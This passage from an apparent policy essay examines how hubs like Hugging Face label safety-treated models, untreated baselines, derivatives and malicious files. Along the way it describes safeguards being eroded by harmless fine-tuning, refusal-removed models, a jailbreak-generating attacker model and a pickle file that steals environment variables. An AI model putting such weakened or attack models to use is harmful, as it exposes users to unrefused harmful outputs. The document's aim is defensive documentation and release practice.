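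They argue that community reporting, reputation and action by hubs can enforce model licenses without a court, though critics doubt that anyone can enforce them. They also tell researchers who fear new restrictions that disclosure imposes little burden and, unlike a ban on certain uses, doesn't limit what anyone may study. The burden is small for a ten-line record but probably not for the full card, which might discourage a small group from publishing its baselines at all.

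### A baseline listed as its own parent

The Deep Ignorance baseline's page has an error message that "the base model loops to the model itself" where Hugging Face normally shows a model's family tree. The parent link in the metadata points back to the same page.

Someone may have copied the metadata from another model in the suite, as EleutherAI did with the card's text. The unfiltered baseline is the parent of the version with circuit breaking, but the baseline was trained from scratch and has no parent. An empty field would be correct, but it can also mean that the uploader forgot to fill it in. The record needs an explicit value, such as "none", to distinguish the two cases.

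The error is harmless to someone reading the page, but it could disable a safety tool. A program that looked for warnings on a model's ancestors would either follow the loop forever or stop and report nothing. Even a correct tree would not connect the baseline to the filtered models, because they aren't descended from it.

### Eighteen checkpoints under one label

The *LLM-Safety* repository on Hugging Face, which holds the failed repairs described earlier, has a different problem because it combines models that differ in safety. Its author lists 18 checkpoints, plus seven adapters for a Llama model. They include models trained to refuse harmful requests, a model whose safety fell after medical fine-tuning, several attempted repairs, and one that the author made to comply with harmful requests. The last is in a folder called "model_harmful_merged", and the author warns on the card that that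 model "should not be served".

The repository has one metadata block for all of these, so neither a "safety" tag nor an "unsafe" tag would be accurate for both the harmful model and the better ones. A hub could apply the most serious warning to the whole repository, but if only one of the 18 deserved it, the warning would be a false alarm for the other 17, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

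A programmer loads one of these models by adding a folder name to the usual line of code, so a useful record has to identify the folder as well as the repository. The author already keeps separate notes in each adapter's folder, but they lack a standard file that software can find and read. Putting every model in its own repository, as Hugging Face recommends, would also work but would make the comparison harder to follow.

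### An example record

The two records below are examples, not a standard. They describe the Deep Ignorance baseline model and its strongly filtered counterpart, using facts and scores from EleutherAI's model card.

```
# Illustration only
model: EleutherAI/deep-ignorance-unfiltered
revision: global_step11921
weights_hash: (computed from the files)
role: baseline
parent: none
compare_with: EleutherAI/deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter
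intervention: none
hazard: biothreat knowledge
test: WMDP-Bio, average of two versions
result: 39.66%
warning: no refusal training
intended_use: research only
```

```
# Illustration only
model: EleutherAI/deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter
revision: global_step11921
weights_hash: (computed from the files)
role: treated
parent: none
compare_with: EleutherAI/deep-ignorance-unfiltered
intervention: strong filter in both training stages
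hazard: biothreat knowledge
test: WMDP-Bio, average of two versions
result: 29.90%
warning: no refusal training
intended_use: research only
```

The revision is EleutherAI's name for the final checkpoint. The record also needs a hash, because a repository's owner can later attach the same revision name to different weights. The "compare_with" field links siblings, which the family tree does not do.

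Suppose a deployment tool reads the record before loading a model and compares it with what the user asked for.

| User's request | Baseline | Filtered sibling |
|---|---|---|
| A model for a public chatbot | Stop: research only, no refusal training | Stop: research only, no refusal training |
| An untreated control for an experiment | Load | Stop: the role is "treated" |
| A model with filtered training data | Stop and suggest the sibling | Load |

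The first row shows why the role alone isn't enough. A tool that rejected baselines and accepted treated models would put the filtered model, which has never learned to refuse anything, in a public chatbot. The second row protects researchers from running an experiment on the wrong checkpoint and publishing the result.

The filtered model's record doesn't justify calling it hardened, because its score was measured before tampering. To support that label, EleutherAI would need to include scores for both models after the same attack.

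### What derivatives should inherit

Most people will load a derivative model, whose hash won't match either record. A tool then has to determine which parts of the parent model's record still apply.

Suppose a test costs $100, and wrongly trusting an unprotected model costs $10,000 on average. If the chance that the derivative is unprotected is p, using it untested costs p × $10,000 on average, so testing is cheaper whenever p is above 1%. These amounts are invented, but harm usually costs much more than a test, so even a small doubt justifies testing.

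A claim of protection should lapse when the weights change, because the change may have broken the safeguard. A warning should remain until someone retests the model, because until then nothing has shown that the danger is gone. In their template, Chae and colleagues include the first rule by limiting safety claims to one release and checkpoint and telling developers of derivatives to run new tests, but they include no matching rule for warnings.

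The clearest support for the first rule is that harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of both the *LLM-Safety* model and the circuit-broken Deep Ignorance models. But the rule can be too strict. The claim for the filtered Deep Ignorance models would have lapsed even though they kept their protection through harmless fine-tuning.

A warning should stay on a model even after a change meant to remove the danger. The full-strength repair in *LLM-Safety* made the model less safe, and a rule that dropped warnings whenever someone announced a repair would have removed that model's warning.

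A protection claim also lapses after compression, though many compressed copies probably keep the protection. Warnings are more likely to stay accurate, because a refusal-removed model rarely starts refusing again when it is compressed. Passing on the warning to the thousands of copies that 10a Labs counted would therefore produce few false alarms.

A merged model should lose every parent's protection claims and keep every parent's warnings. But warnings accumulate. If one model in ten has a warning, a merge of four independently chosen models has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, chance of having at least one. Merging four of these merged models, with sixteen different ancestors, raises the chance to 81%. Users would learn very little from a warning that appears on most merged models. Each warning should therefore include the hazard and the ancestor it came from, so that a developer knows which test would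 clear it.

The next table estimates the cost of the first rule for 1,000 derivatives of one protected model. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Derivatives | Protection lost | Protection kept (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| Merging | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 250 | 150 | 100 |

The rule catches all 245 unprotected models but raises 755 false alarms, about three for each correct one. Exempting compressed copies would cut the false alarms to 125 but miss 70 unprotected copies. Sharing test results is a better solution, because many users download the same compressed file. One result tied to the file's hash can cover every copy, including re-uploads under other names. If the 700 compressed copies were only 50 different files, 50 tests would be enough.

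Hashes cause some false alarms, because converting a model to another file format can change the hash without changing any weights. A new system prompt or a missing chat template can also change how the model behaves while leaving the hash of the weights the same, so the record should include the settings used in the test.

The retest also has to measure the property claimed. A test of a model's answers could restore a claim about what the model knows, but not a claim that the model resists tampering, because of Rosati and colleagues' rewriting attack.

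### Self-declared, signed and tested records

Uploaders can fill in a record for free, but the Deep Ignorance baseline's parent link and the license changes that Laufer and colleagues counted suggest that errors are common. Software can catch some of these errors. Bennet describes an SPDX tool that compares metadata from several sources, including Hugging Face and GitHub, and flags conflicts such as different licenses. A similar check could flag a model labeled "baseline" in one place and "protected" in another.

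Self-declaration works better for warnings than for claims of protection. A tool can accept a warning without further proof, since laboratories have little reason to invent one. A claim of protection may attract users, and a developer may believe the claim without having tested the model.

A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A signed record shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. If the record includes the hash, it also shows which file the author meant. Chae and colleagues suggest signing model cards but leave the details to future work.

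The signature doesn't show that the record is true. In the invented example of a university group that swaps its protected and baseline folders, the group would put valid signatures on two false records. A hash would help only if the group had computed it during training, before the swap.

Signing also suits the rule that protection claims lapse in modified copies better than the rule that warnings carry over. When someone compresses a protected model, its hash changes, so the signed record no longer matches and the claim lapses automatically. A signed warning also stops matching, so to keep it, a tool has to follow the parent link to the original record, which fails if the uploader left the link out. Hugging Face recommends adding the link to compressed copies, but it could also compare new uploads with existing models and suggest the likely parent.

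Of the three methods, only tests provide evidence about behavior. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes an unfinished system that could support them. A score gets a "verified" badge if the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a particular open-source testing program. Anyone can propose a score for another person's model, and the score appears on the model's page as community-provided while the proposal is open. An outside researcher could therefore publish a poor safety result without the uploader's approval.

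The examples of approved tests cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but not refusals or dangerous abilities. The fields listed for a score include the version of the test data but not of the model. In *LLM-Safety*, a verified score could belong to any of 18 checkpoints unless the tester named one in the notes. Adding a field for the hash would fix this.

A hub-run test can still give a misleading result. One of the Llama adapters in *LLM-Safety* gave an unsafe answer to only about 2 of 550 harmful prompts, the best raw safety result in its comparison. But it produced only 35 different responses to those prompts, and distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones barely better than chance. The author marked it "do not deploy". A hub that tested it only on harmful prompts would have given it the top score, so a useful safety test has to include harmless requests. Uploaders could also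 train a model on the test questions if they were all public, which is a reason to keep some private.

Testing all 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would be expensive and mostly pointless, since few claim to be protected. A hub could accept uploaders' warnings without testing them and require a test only when someone wants to display a claim that a model is protected.

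## Hub warnings, access limits and withholding

The notice "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe" on Hugging Face's website means that a file may run harmful code on the computer that opens it, not that the model gives harmful answers. The hub has no equivalent notice for harmful answers, so people may take this one, or its absence, as a judgment of how the model behaves.

### Two meanings of "unsafe"

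The notice appears on Hugging Face's *unsafe-model*, a repository for testing the scanner. The flagged file is 751 bytes, too small to hold a working language model. The scanner flagged it because it calls `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code.

A weights file can contain such a command if it uses pickle, long the default format for the PyTorch library. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which the computer follows when it loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that attackers can use this to run their own code. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of them, which removes this danger but doesn't change the model's answers.

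The word "safe" is no more informative. In a 2025 listing, *safe_model* from Protect AI, a company that makes scanners, had no weights, only a settings file and a 24-byte README. Given the company's business, "safe" probably refers to the files, but the README is too short to explain much.

If a model with its refusals removed is saved in safetensors, the scanners find no dangerous code. Its files may get a "Safe" badge like the one beside a settings file in ank13's *testing-malicious-models*, another test repository. A visitor who sees "uncensored" in the model's name could then conclude that Hugging Face checked the model and found it acceptable. Visitors could also mistake a model that refuses every harmful request for a harmful one if it comes in a pickle file that triggers the notice.

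Some of the documentation encourages this reading. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* advises owners to delete a suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". It would appear so even if it also contained a model trained to deceive its users. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a tool that "detects malicious behavior in machine learning models". The phrase refers to code hidden in the files, but to a safety researcher it would suggest a test for deception.

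Programmers may meet a third meaning of "unsafe" in the code checker Bandit. According to *B615*, Bandit reports an "unsafe" Hugging Face download when the program doesn't specify a fixed version of the model, so it would give the same report for a protected model and its baseline.

There is no record of anyone mistaking a clean scan for a rating of a model's answers, so this is only a plausible risk. Hugging Face could easily reduce it by changing "unsafe" to "may run harmful code".

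### What the hub can show or block

Hugging Face has five tools that could warn people about a model or keep them from downloading it.

| Tool | Who applies it | What a visitor to the page sees | What happens when code loads the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan notice | The hub, after each upload | A message and badges on files | Usually no message |
| Sensitive-content tag | The author | A notice to click through | Probably no message |
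| Access form | The author | A form to accept | An error without approved access and a token |
| Disabled repository | The hub | A message that access is disabled | The download should fail |
| Removal | The hub or the author | No model page | The download fails, but saved copies still work |

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository. A file may lack a scan badge because its scan is pending or has failed, so a missing badge does not show that the file is clean.

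An older analysis, Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value*, found that users who loaded flagged models through code got no warning. It also found 3,354 models that could run their own code, 1,347 (40%) of which had no "unsafe" mark. Protect AI sells a competing scanner. The 40% figure is probably out of date because Hugging Face has since added outside scanners. VirusTotal (2025), one of the new partners, says its results appear when someone browses a file on the site.

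People who never browse the site have to request the scan results. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, someone who downloads models from the command line wanted to see the results before downloading. The reply pointed to an option in Hugging Face's programming tools that is off by default.

An author can add the sensitive-content tag "not-for-all-audiences" to a model's metadata, and visitors then have to click "View content" to continue. Other people can propose the tag, but according to Hugging Face it appears only after the author accepts the change. no-mad, a member of Hugging Face's staff, proposed it for one model in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. Another user, Impulse2000, proposed it for an "abliterated" image model in *Add not-for-all-audiances tag to comply with HF guidelines*.

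The tag is a poor warning for an untreated baseline. The notice mentions "sensitive content", which most people would probably take to mean sex or violence, and doesn't describe how the model behaves. It can also cover the wrong part of the page. On wrmcodeblocks' *contentmoderator*, it hides the model card until the visitor clicks, but leaves the commands for running the model visible.

**Access forms.** Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains how authors can require people to share their username and email address before downloading a model. Approval is automatic unless the author chooses to review each request. The author can change the form's text and add questions or checkboxes. For an invented baseline, the metadata might look like this:

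```
extra_gated_heading: "This is an untreated baseline"
extra_gated_prompt: "It has had no refusal training.
  For the protected version, use harbor-8b-protected."
extra_gated_fields:
  I need the untreated control: checkbox
```

An access form is the only one of the five tools that shows an author's own warning to someone who wants to load the model from code. People can request access only in a browser, and their scripts then need a token, a password-like code tied to an account with access. In the invented example of 1,000 downloaders, 40% reached the model card and 4.8% changed their behavior. If everyone had to fill in a form containing the warning and the other percentages stayed the same, 12% would change their behavior.

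That estimate is too high for organizations, because one person can accept the form for everyone. Hugging Face suggests that one member of a company request access and then create a token for the company's production application. Colleagues who maintain the application may never see the form. Exoscale's *deploy gated model* describes a hosting service that needs the token only once, to import the model, and then uses its own stored copy. Authors can withdraw anyone's access at any time, but that wouldn't delete the stored copy.

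Forms can also keep researchers out when authors review requests by hand. In hallowheart's *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, someone from the Harbin Institute of Technology asks Meta to reconsider a rejected request for an image model they wanted for robotics research. On the command line, rejected users see an error message, as in the forum thread *Cannot download models*. Automatic approval avoids these rejections and still shows everyone the warning, so it suits most baselines better.

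The hub itself can also block access to a repository. The page for azharmobinok's *image2text* shows the message "Access to this model has been disabled", with the reason "Gated model without any content".

On removal, ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party copy of the hub's rules, describes clear violations of the policy or the law as "subject to immediate action". Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasizes consent to what users see and to how the hub's content represents people. A badly labeled baseline model doesn't fit either concern well.

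A visitor who finds a mislabeled model can report it. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the possible reasons as an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other", so a false label would probably go under "other". The report opens a public discussion on the repository, which later visitors can read even if the author never replies.

Moderators would have trouble judging many of these reports. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point out that an AI model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but someone has to run a model called "protected" to check whether it refuses harmful requests.

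Removing a model from a hub doesn't remove its copies. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned AI models of real people, users organized to save the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Few people would make that effort for an untreated baseline, but accounts that copy models automatically can copy one even if nobody is trying to save it.

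### A flagged repository that stayed online

On May 5, 2026, the security researcher Hala Ali reported a repository called "test-lora-weights" to Hugging Face. According to Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026), loading either of two files in the repository ran commands that identified the user and the machine, read system files, collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

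Ali recommended removing the repository. The report is one person's account and doesn't include the outcome, so Hugging Face may have acted soon afterwards. The report shows that a flag doesn't automatically block downloads. Someone who loaded the files from a script could have run the attack without seeing the flag. The word "test" in the name may also have made the repository look harmless.

A hub that flags dangerous files but keeps them available seems unlikely to automatically block a model for answering harmful requests. Scanners make mistakes and security researchers need samples, which are both reasons to keep flagged files online. The case for keeping untreated baselines online is even stronger, because they don't attack anyone's computer. The hub's main choice is how to warn people about them.

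### What studies of software warnings found

Nobody seems to have tested warnings about a model's behavior, so the best evidence comes from other software. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a website's identity, and 70.2% of Chrome's.

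The gap between the two browsers suggests that a warning's design matters, though the comparison was not an experiment and the browsers have different users. Firefox could also remember a user's exceptions, so its users may have seen fewer repeated warnings.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on a new version of Chrome's certificate warning that made the safe choice the most prominent button. Nearly 30% more users stayed away from the site, even though the researchers failed to make the warning easy to understand. This is encouraging for model hubs, because a good default can protect the many readers who won't know what "untreated baseline" means.

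People also get used to warnings quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people viewing repeated warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second viewing, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a three-week field experiment by some of the same researchers, found that people also became less likely to obey repeated warnings about phone apps.

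Package deprecation notices are closer to what programmers would see. On npm, a large library of JavaScript packages, an author can mark a release as deprecated, and the installer prints a message. Cogo, Oliva and Hassan (2021) found in *Deprecation of Packages and Releases in Software Ecosystems* that 27% of packages with dependencies used at least one deprecated release directly, and 54% did when indirect use through other packages was counted.

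Those percentages don't measure how many people ignored a message, because some programmers adopted a release before its author deprecated it. In 66% of the packages with a deprecated release, every release was deprecated, so programmers couldn't just move to another version. A warning on a baseline should therefore name the protected model as the alternative.

The browser results are probably an upper limit on how well warnings would work on model hubs. A browser warning fills the screen and interrupts someone who is sitting there, and going back is usually easy. A message during model loading may be one line among hundreds, and a developer who has already built something around the model has more to lose by stopping. Developers have more technical knowledge than the average web user, but the npm figures suggest that they still use software that carries a warning. The direction of the findings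 is likely to transfer, since people get used to repeated messages in any program, but the exact percentages are unlikely to.

### The case for a warning at load time

The argument for showing a warning when code loads a model has five premises:

1. Loading reaches people who never open the model's page.
2. The software can tell which models need a warning.
3. A person will see the warning.
4. Some of the people who see it will choose differently.
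5. This benefit is greater than the cost in fatigue and stigma.

The premise about loading is the strongest, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine has to load it, however they found it. But customers of a service such as Featherless never load the weights themselves, so the service would have to pass the warning on.

The software can identify the right models only if their metadata includes a role, as in the example records in the previous section. Someone could upload a copy without that metadata, either to evade the warning or by accident.

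The weakest assumption is that a person will see the warning. Many programs load models on servers, where messages go into a log that people read only when something breaks. A company might run the same script every night for a year without anyone noticing the warning.

Stopping the program would solve this problem. The loading software could raise an error unless the programmer had confirmed the model's role, with a setting such as the invented `accept_role` here:

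```
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/harbor-8b-baseline",
    accept_role="untreated-baseline")
```

Hugging Face's software already has a similar setting for a different danger. Some models need extra Python code from their repository, which runs only if the programmer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, examined more than 600 developer discussions about running such code on five hubs and found "persistent confusion among developers" about what it involves. Programmers can copy the setting from an example without knowing what it allows.

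The same would happen with `accept_role`, but this invented setting names the role, so a colleague who reads the code later can see that the model is a baseline. `trust_remote_code=True` doesn't reveal what the code does. The software could also check the value against the metadata, as the deployment tool in the previous section does. If someone changed the model's name to "harbor-8b-protected" but left the old role in place, the program would stop.

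An error could still break working programs, including experiments that people want to repeat exactly. The hub could limit the damage by requiring the setting only for new uploads.

Some people who see the error will probably choose a different model, at least if the error names the protected version. A developer who needs the baseline can confirm its role in a few seconds.

Warning fatigue is a serious objection to frequent warnings. Only about 5% of the derivatives in Han and Takahashi's census had safety documentation, so warning about every model without it would put warnings on about 95% of them. Programmers would soon paste in whatever setting turned the warnings off. Virus scanning already has this problem. JFrog, whose scanner Hugging Face uses, says that the hub's earlier scans produced many false alarms and that its own tool removes 96% of them. That is a seller's figure, but a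 publisher makes a similar complaint in the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, disputing an "unsafe" warning on a model that rates the severity of software flaws.

A warning shown only on models whose authors declare them unprotected would be rare enough to stay meaningful. But it would miss most models that lack safeguards, and a missing warning could falsely reassure users, just as a missing role word in a model's name could.

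Warnings can also stigmatize the models that carry them. A laboratory that honestly labels its baseline would get a warning, while a hobbyist who uploads a model with no refusals and an empty card would not. Researchers might respond by leaving the field blank. Neutral wording such as "no refusal training" would help. Hugging Face could also ensure that these notices don't lower a model's search ranking, so that laboratories don't lose readers by labeling honestly.

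The case for a printed message is weak because so few people would see it. A required setting is reasonably well justified, as long as it covers only declared research models. An informed researcher would only have to add one line of code, and the browser studies suggest that some uninformed users would decide not to load the model. Hugging Face could test this by requiring the setting for a random half of newly declared baselines and comparing how many people go on to load the protected version.

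### Choices for authors

Researchers don't have to wait for the hub to change anything. They can already choose how freely to release each checkpoint.

| Choice | Can someone load the model without seeing a warning? | Cost to other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Open release with a label | Yes | None |
| Access form, automatic approval | Yes, with a colleague's token or a copy | A minute and an email address |
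| Access form, manual approval | Yes, with a colleague's token or a copy | A wait and possible rejection |
| Restrictive license | Yes | Limits on use |
| Withholding the weights | No, because there is nothing to load | Rebuilding the model or doing without it |

The AI company Lexsi Labs chose a restrictive license in September 2026. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, present SafeTune, a collection of tools for restoring refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. To create weakened models for testing repairs, they fine-tuned four instruct models on harmless data from up to five fields, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused less than before. In the worst case, training a small Llama model on code reduced its average refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%.

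Seth and colleagues plan to release these models in stages. They argue that researchers can compare repair methods fairly only if everyone starts from the same damaged model. They also point out that the models weren't trained on deliberately harmful data, so a lower refusal rate doesn't mean they learned anything dangerous.

The license allows research, evaluation, education and audits free of charge. It prohibits commercial exploitation and any use that weakens the safety of deployed models. Lexsi Labs calls this restriction "the mechanism bounding the dual-use risk", but it is a legal mechanism and doesn't stop anyone from loading the files.

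The ban on commercial exploitation may do more to prevent accidental use than the ban on weakening safety. A company that checks licenses before using a model would reject a SafeTune checkpoint even if nobody there understood the word "drift" at the end of "Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct-gsm8k-sft-drift", where the familiar "Instruct" is easier to notice. But a hobbyist may never check the license, and Laufer and colleagues found that licenses often change in derivatives. Seth and colleagues say that exported checkpoints inherit the licenses of their base models. It isn't clear how this fits with the ban on commercial exploitation when the base model's license allows commercial use.

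SafeTune records each damaged model's loss of refusals, which would be at least as useful to readers as the license. If the figure also appears on the model's page, visitors will know how much weaker the checkpoint is than the original, which a general warning doesn't tell them.

In *DACE* (November 2026), Yu, Wen and colleagues trained two models against each other. One wrote prompts meant to get harmful answers, and the other learned to resist them. They released the defending model but withheld the attacker's weights. They also removed operational details from the public archive of attacks, and they share the full archive only with people who sign an agreement not to misuse it.

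Withholding makes sense for a model built to break other models' safeguards. It also ensures that nobody downloads the attacker by mistake. But it prevents outsiders from testing their own defenses against the same attacker. They could try to rebuild it from the paper, but the list of released code includes training code only for the defender.

DACE's untreated models are ordinary Qwen and Llama instruct models that anyone can already download, so there was no reason to withhold them. Authors can therefore decide checkpoint by checkpoint what to withhold, as Yu and colleagues did for the attacker and the defender.

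An open release with a clear label is enough for most untreated baselines, since people looking for an unsafe model have better options. A model trained to lie or give bad advice can endanger ordinary users, so an automatically approved access form is worth the small inconvenience. Manual approval or withholding is better for the few models with rare and dangerous knowledge or skills.

When authors are unsure, they should start with the stricter choice, because they can open a restricted model later but can't recall an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies of a released model. It lists staged release, in which developers try partial access first, among the methods that need more research.

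### What the conference checklist asks

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to answer a checklist, which Yu and colleagues include in their paper. One question covers safeguards for responsibly releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse". The guidance for that question suggests usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters, but doesn't mention labels or people who use the wrong model by accident.

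A separate question covers whether new assets, such as models and datasets, are "well documented" and whether the documentation comes with them. The guidance calls for details of training, license and limitations. Those details could include a statement that a model is an untreated baseline, but the question doesn't require one. It also doesn't cover whether readers can tell the protected models from the unprotected ones by their names and model cards.

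A laboratory could therefore answer "yes" to both questions after uploading a protected model and its baseline with similar names and the same model card. Another question would address this: "If you release models without the protection you studied, does each model's own page say so in its first line?" Authors would answer it while preparing the paper, when they still remember which checkpoint is which.
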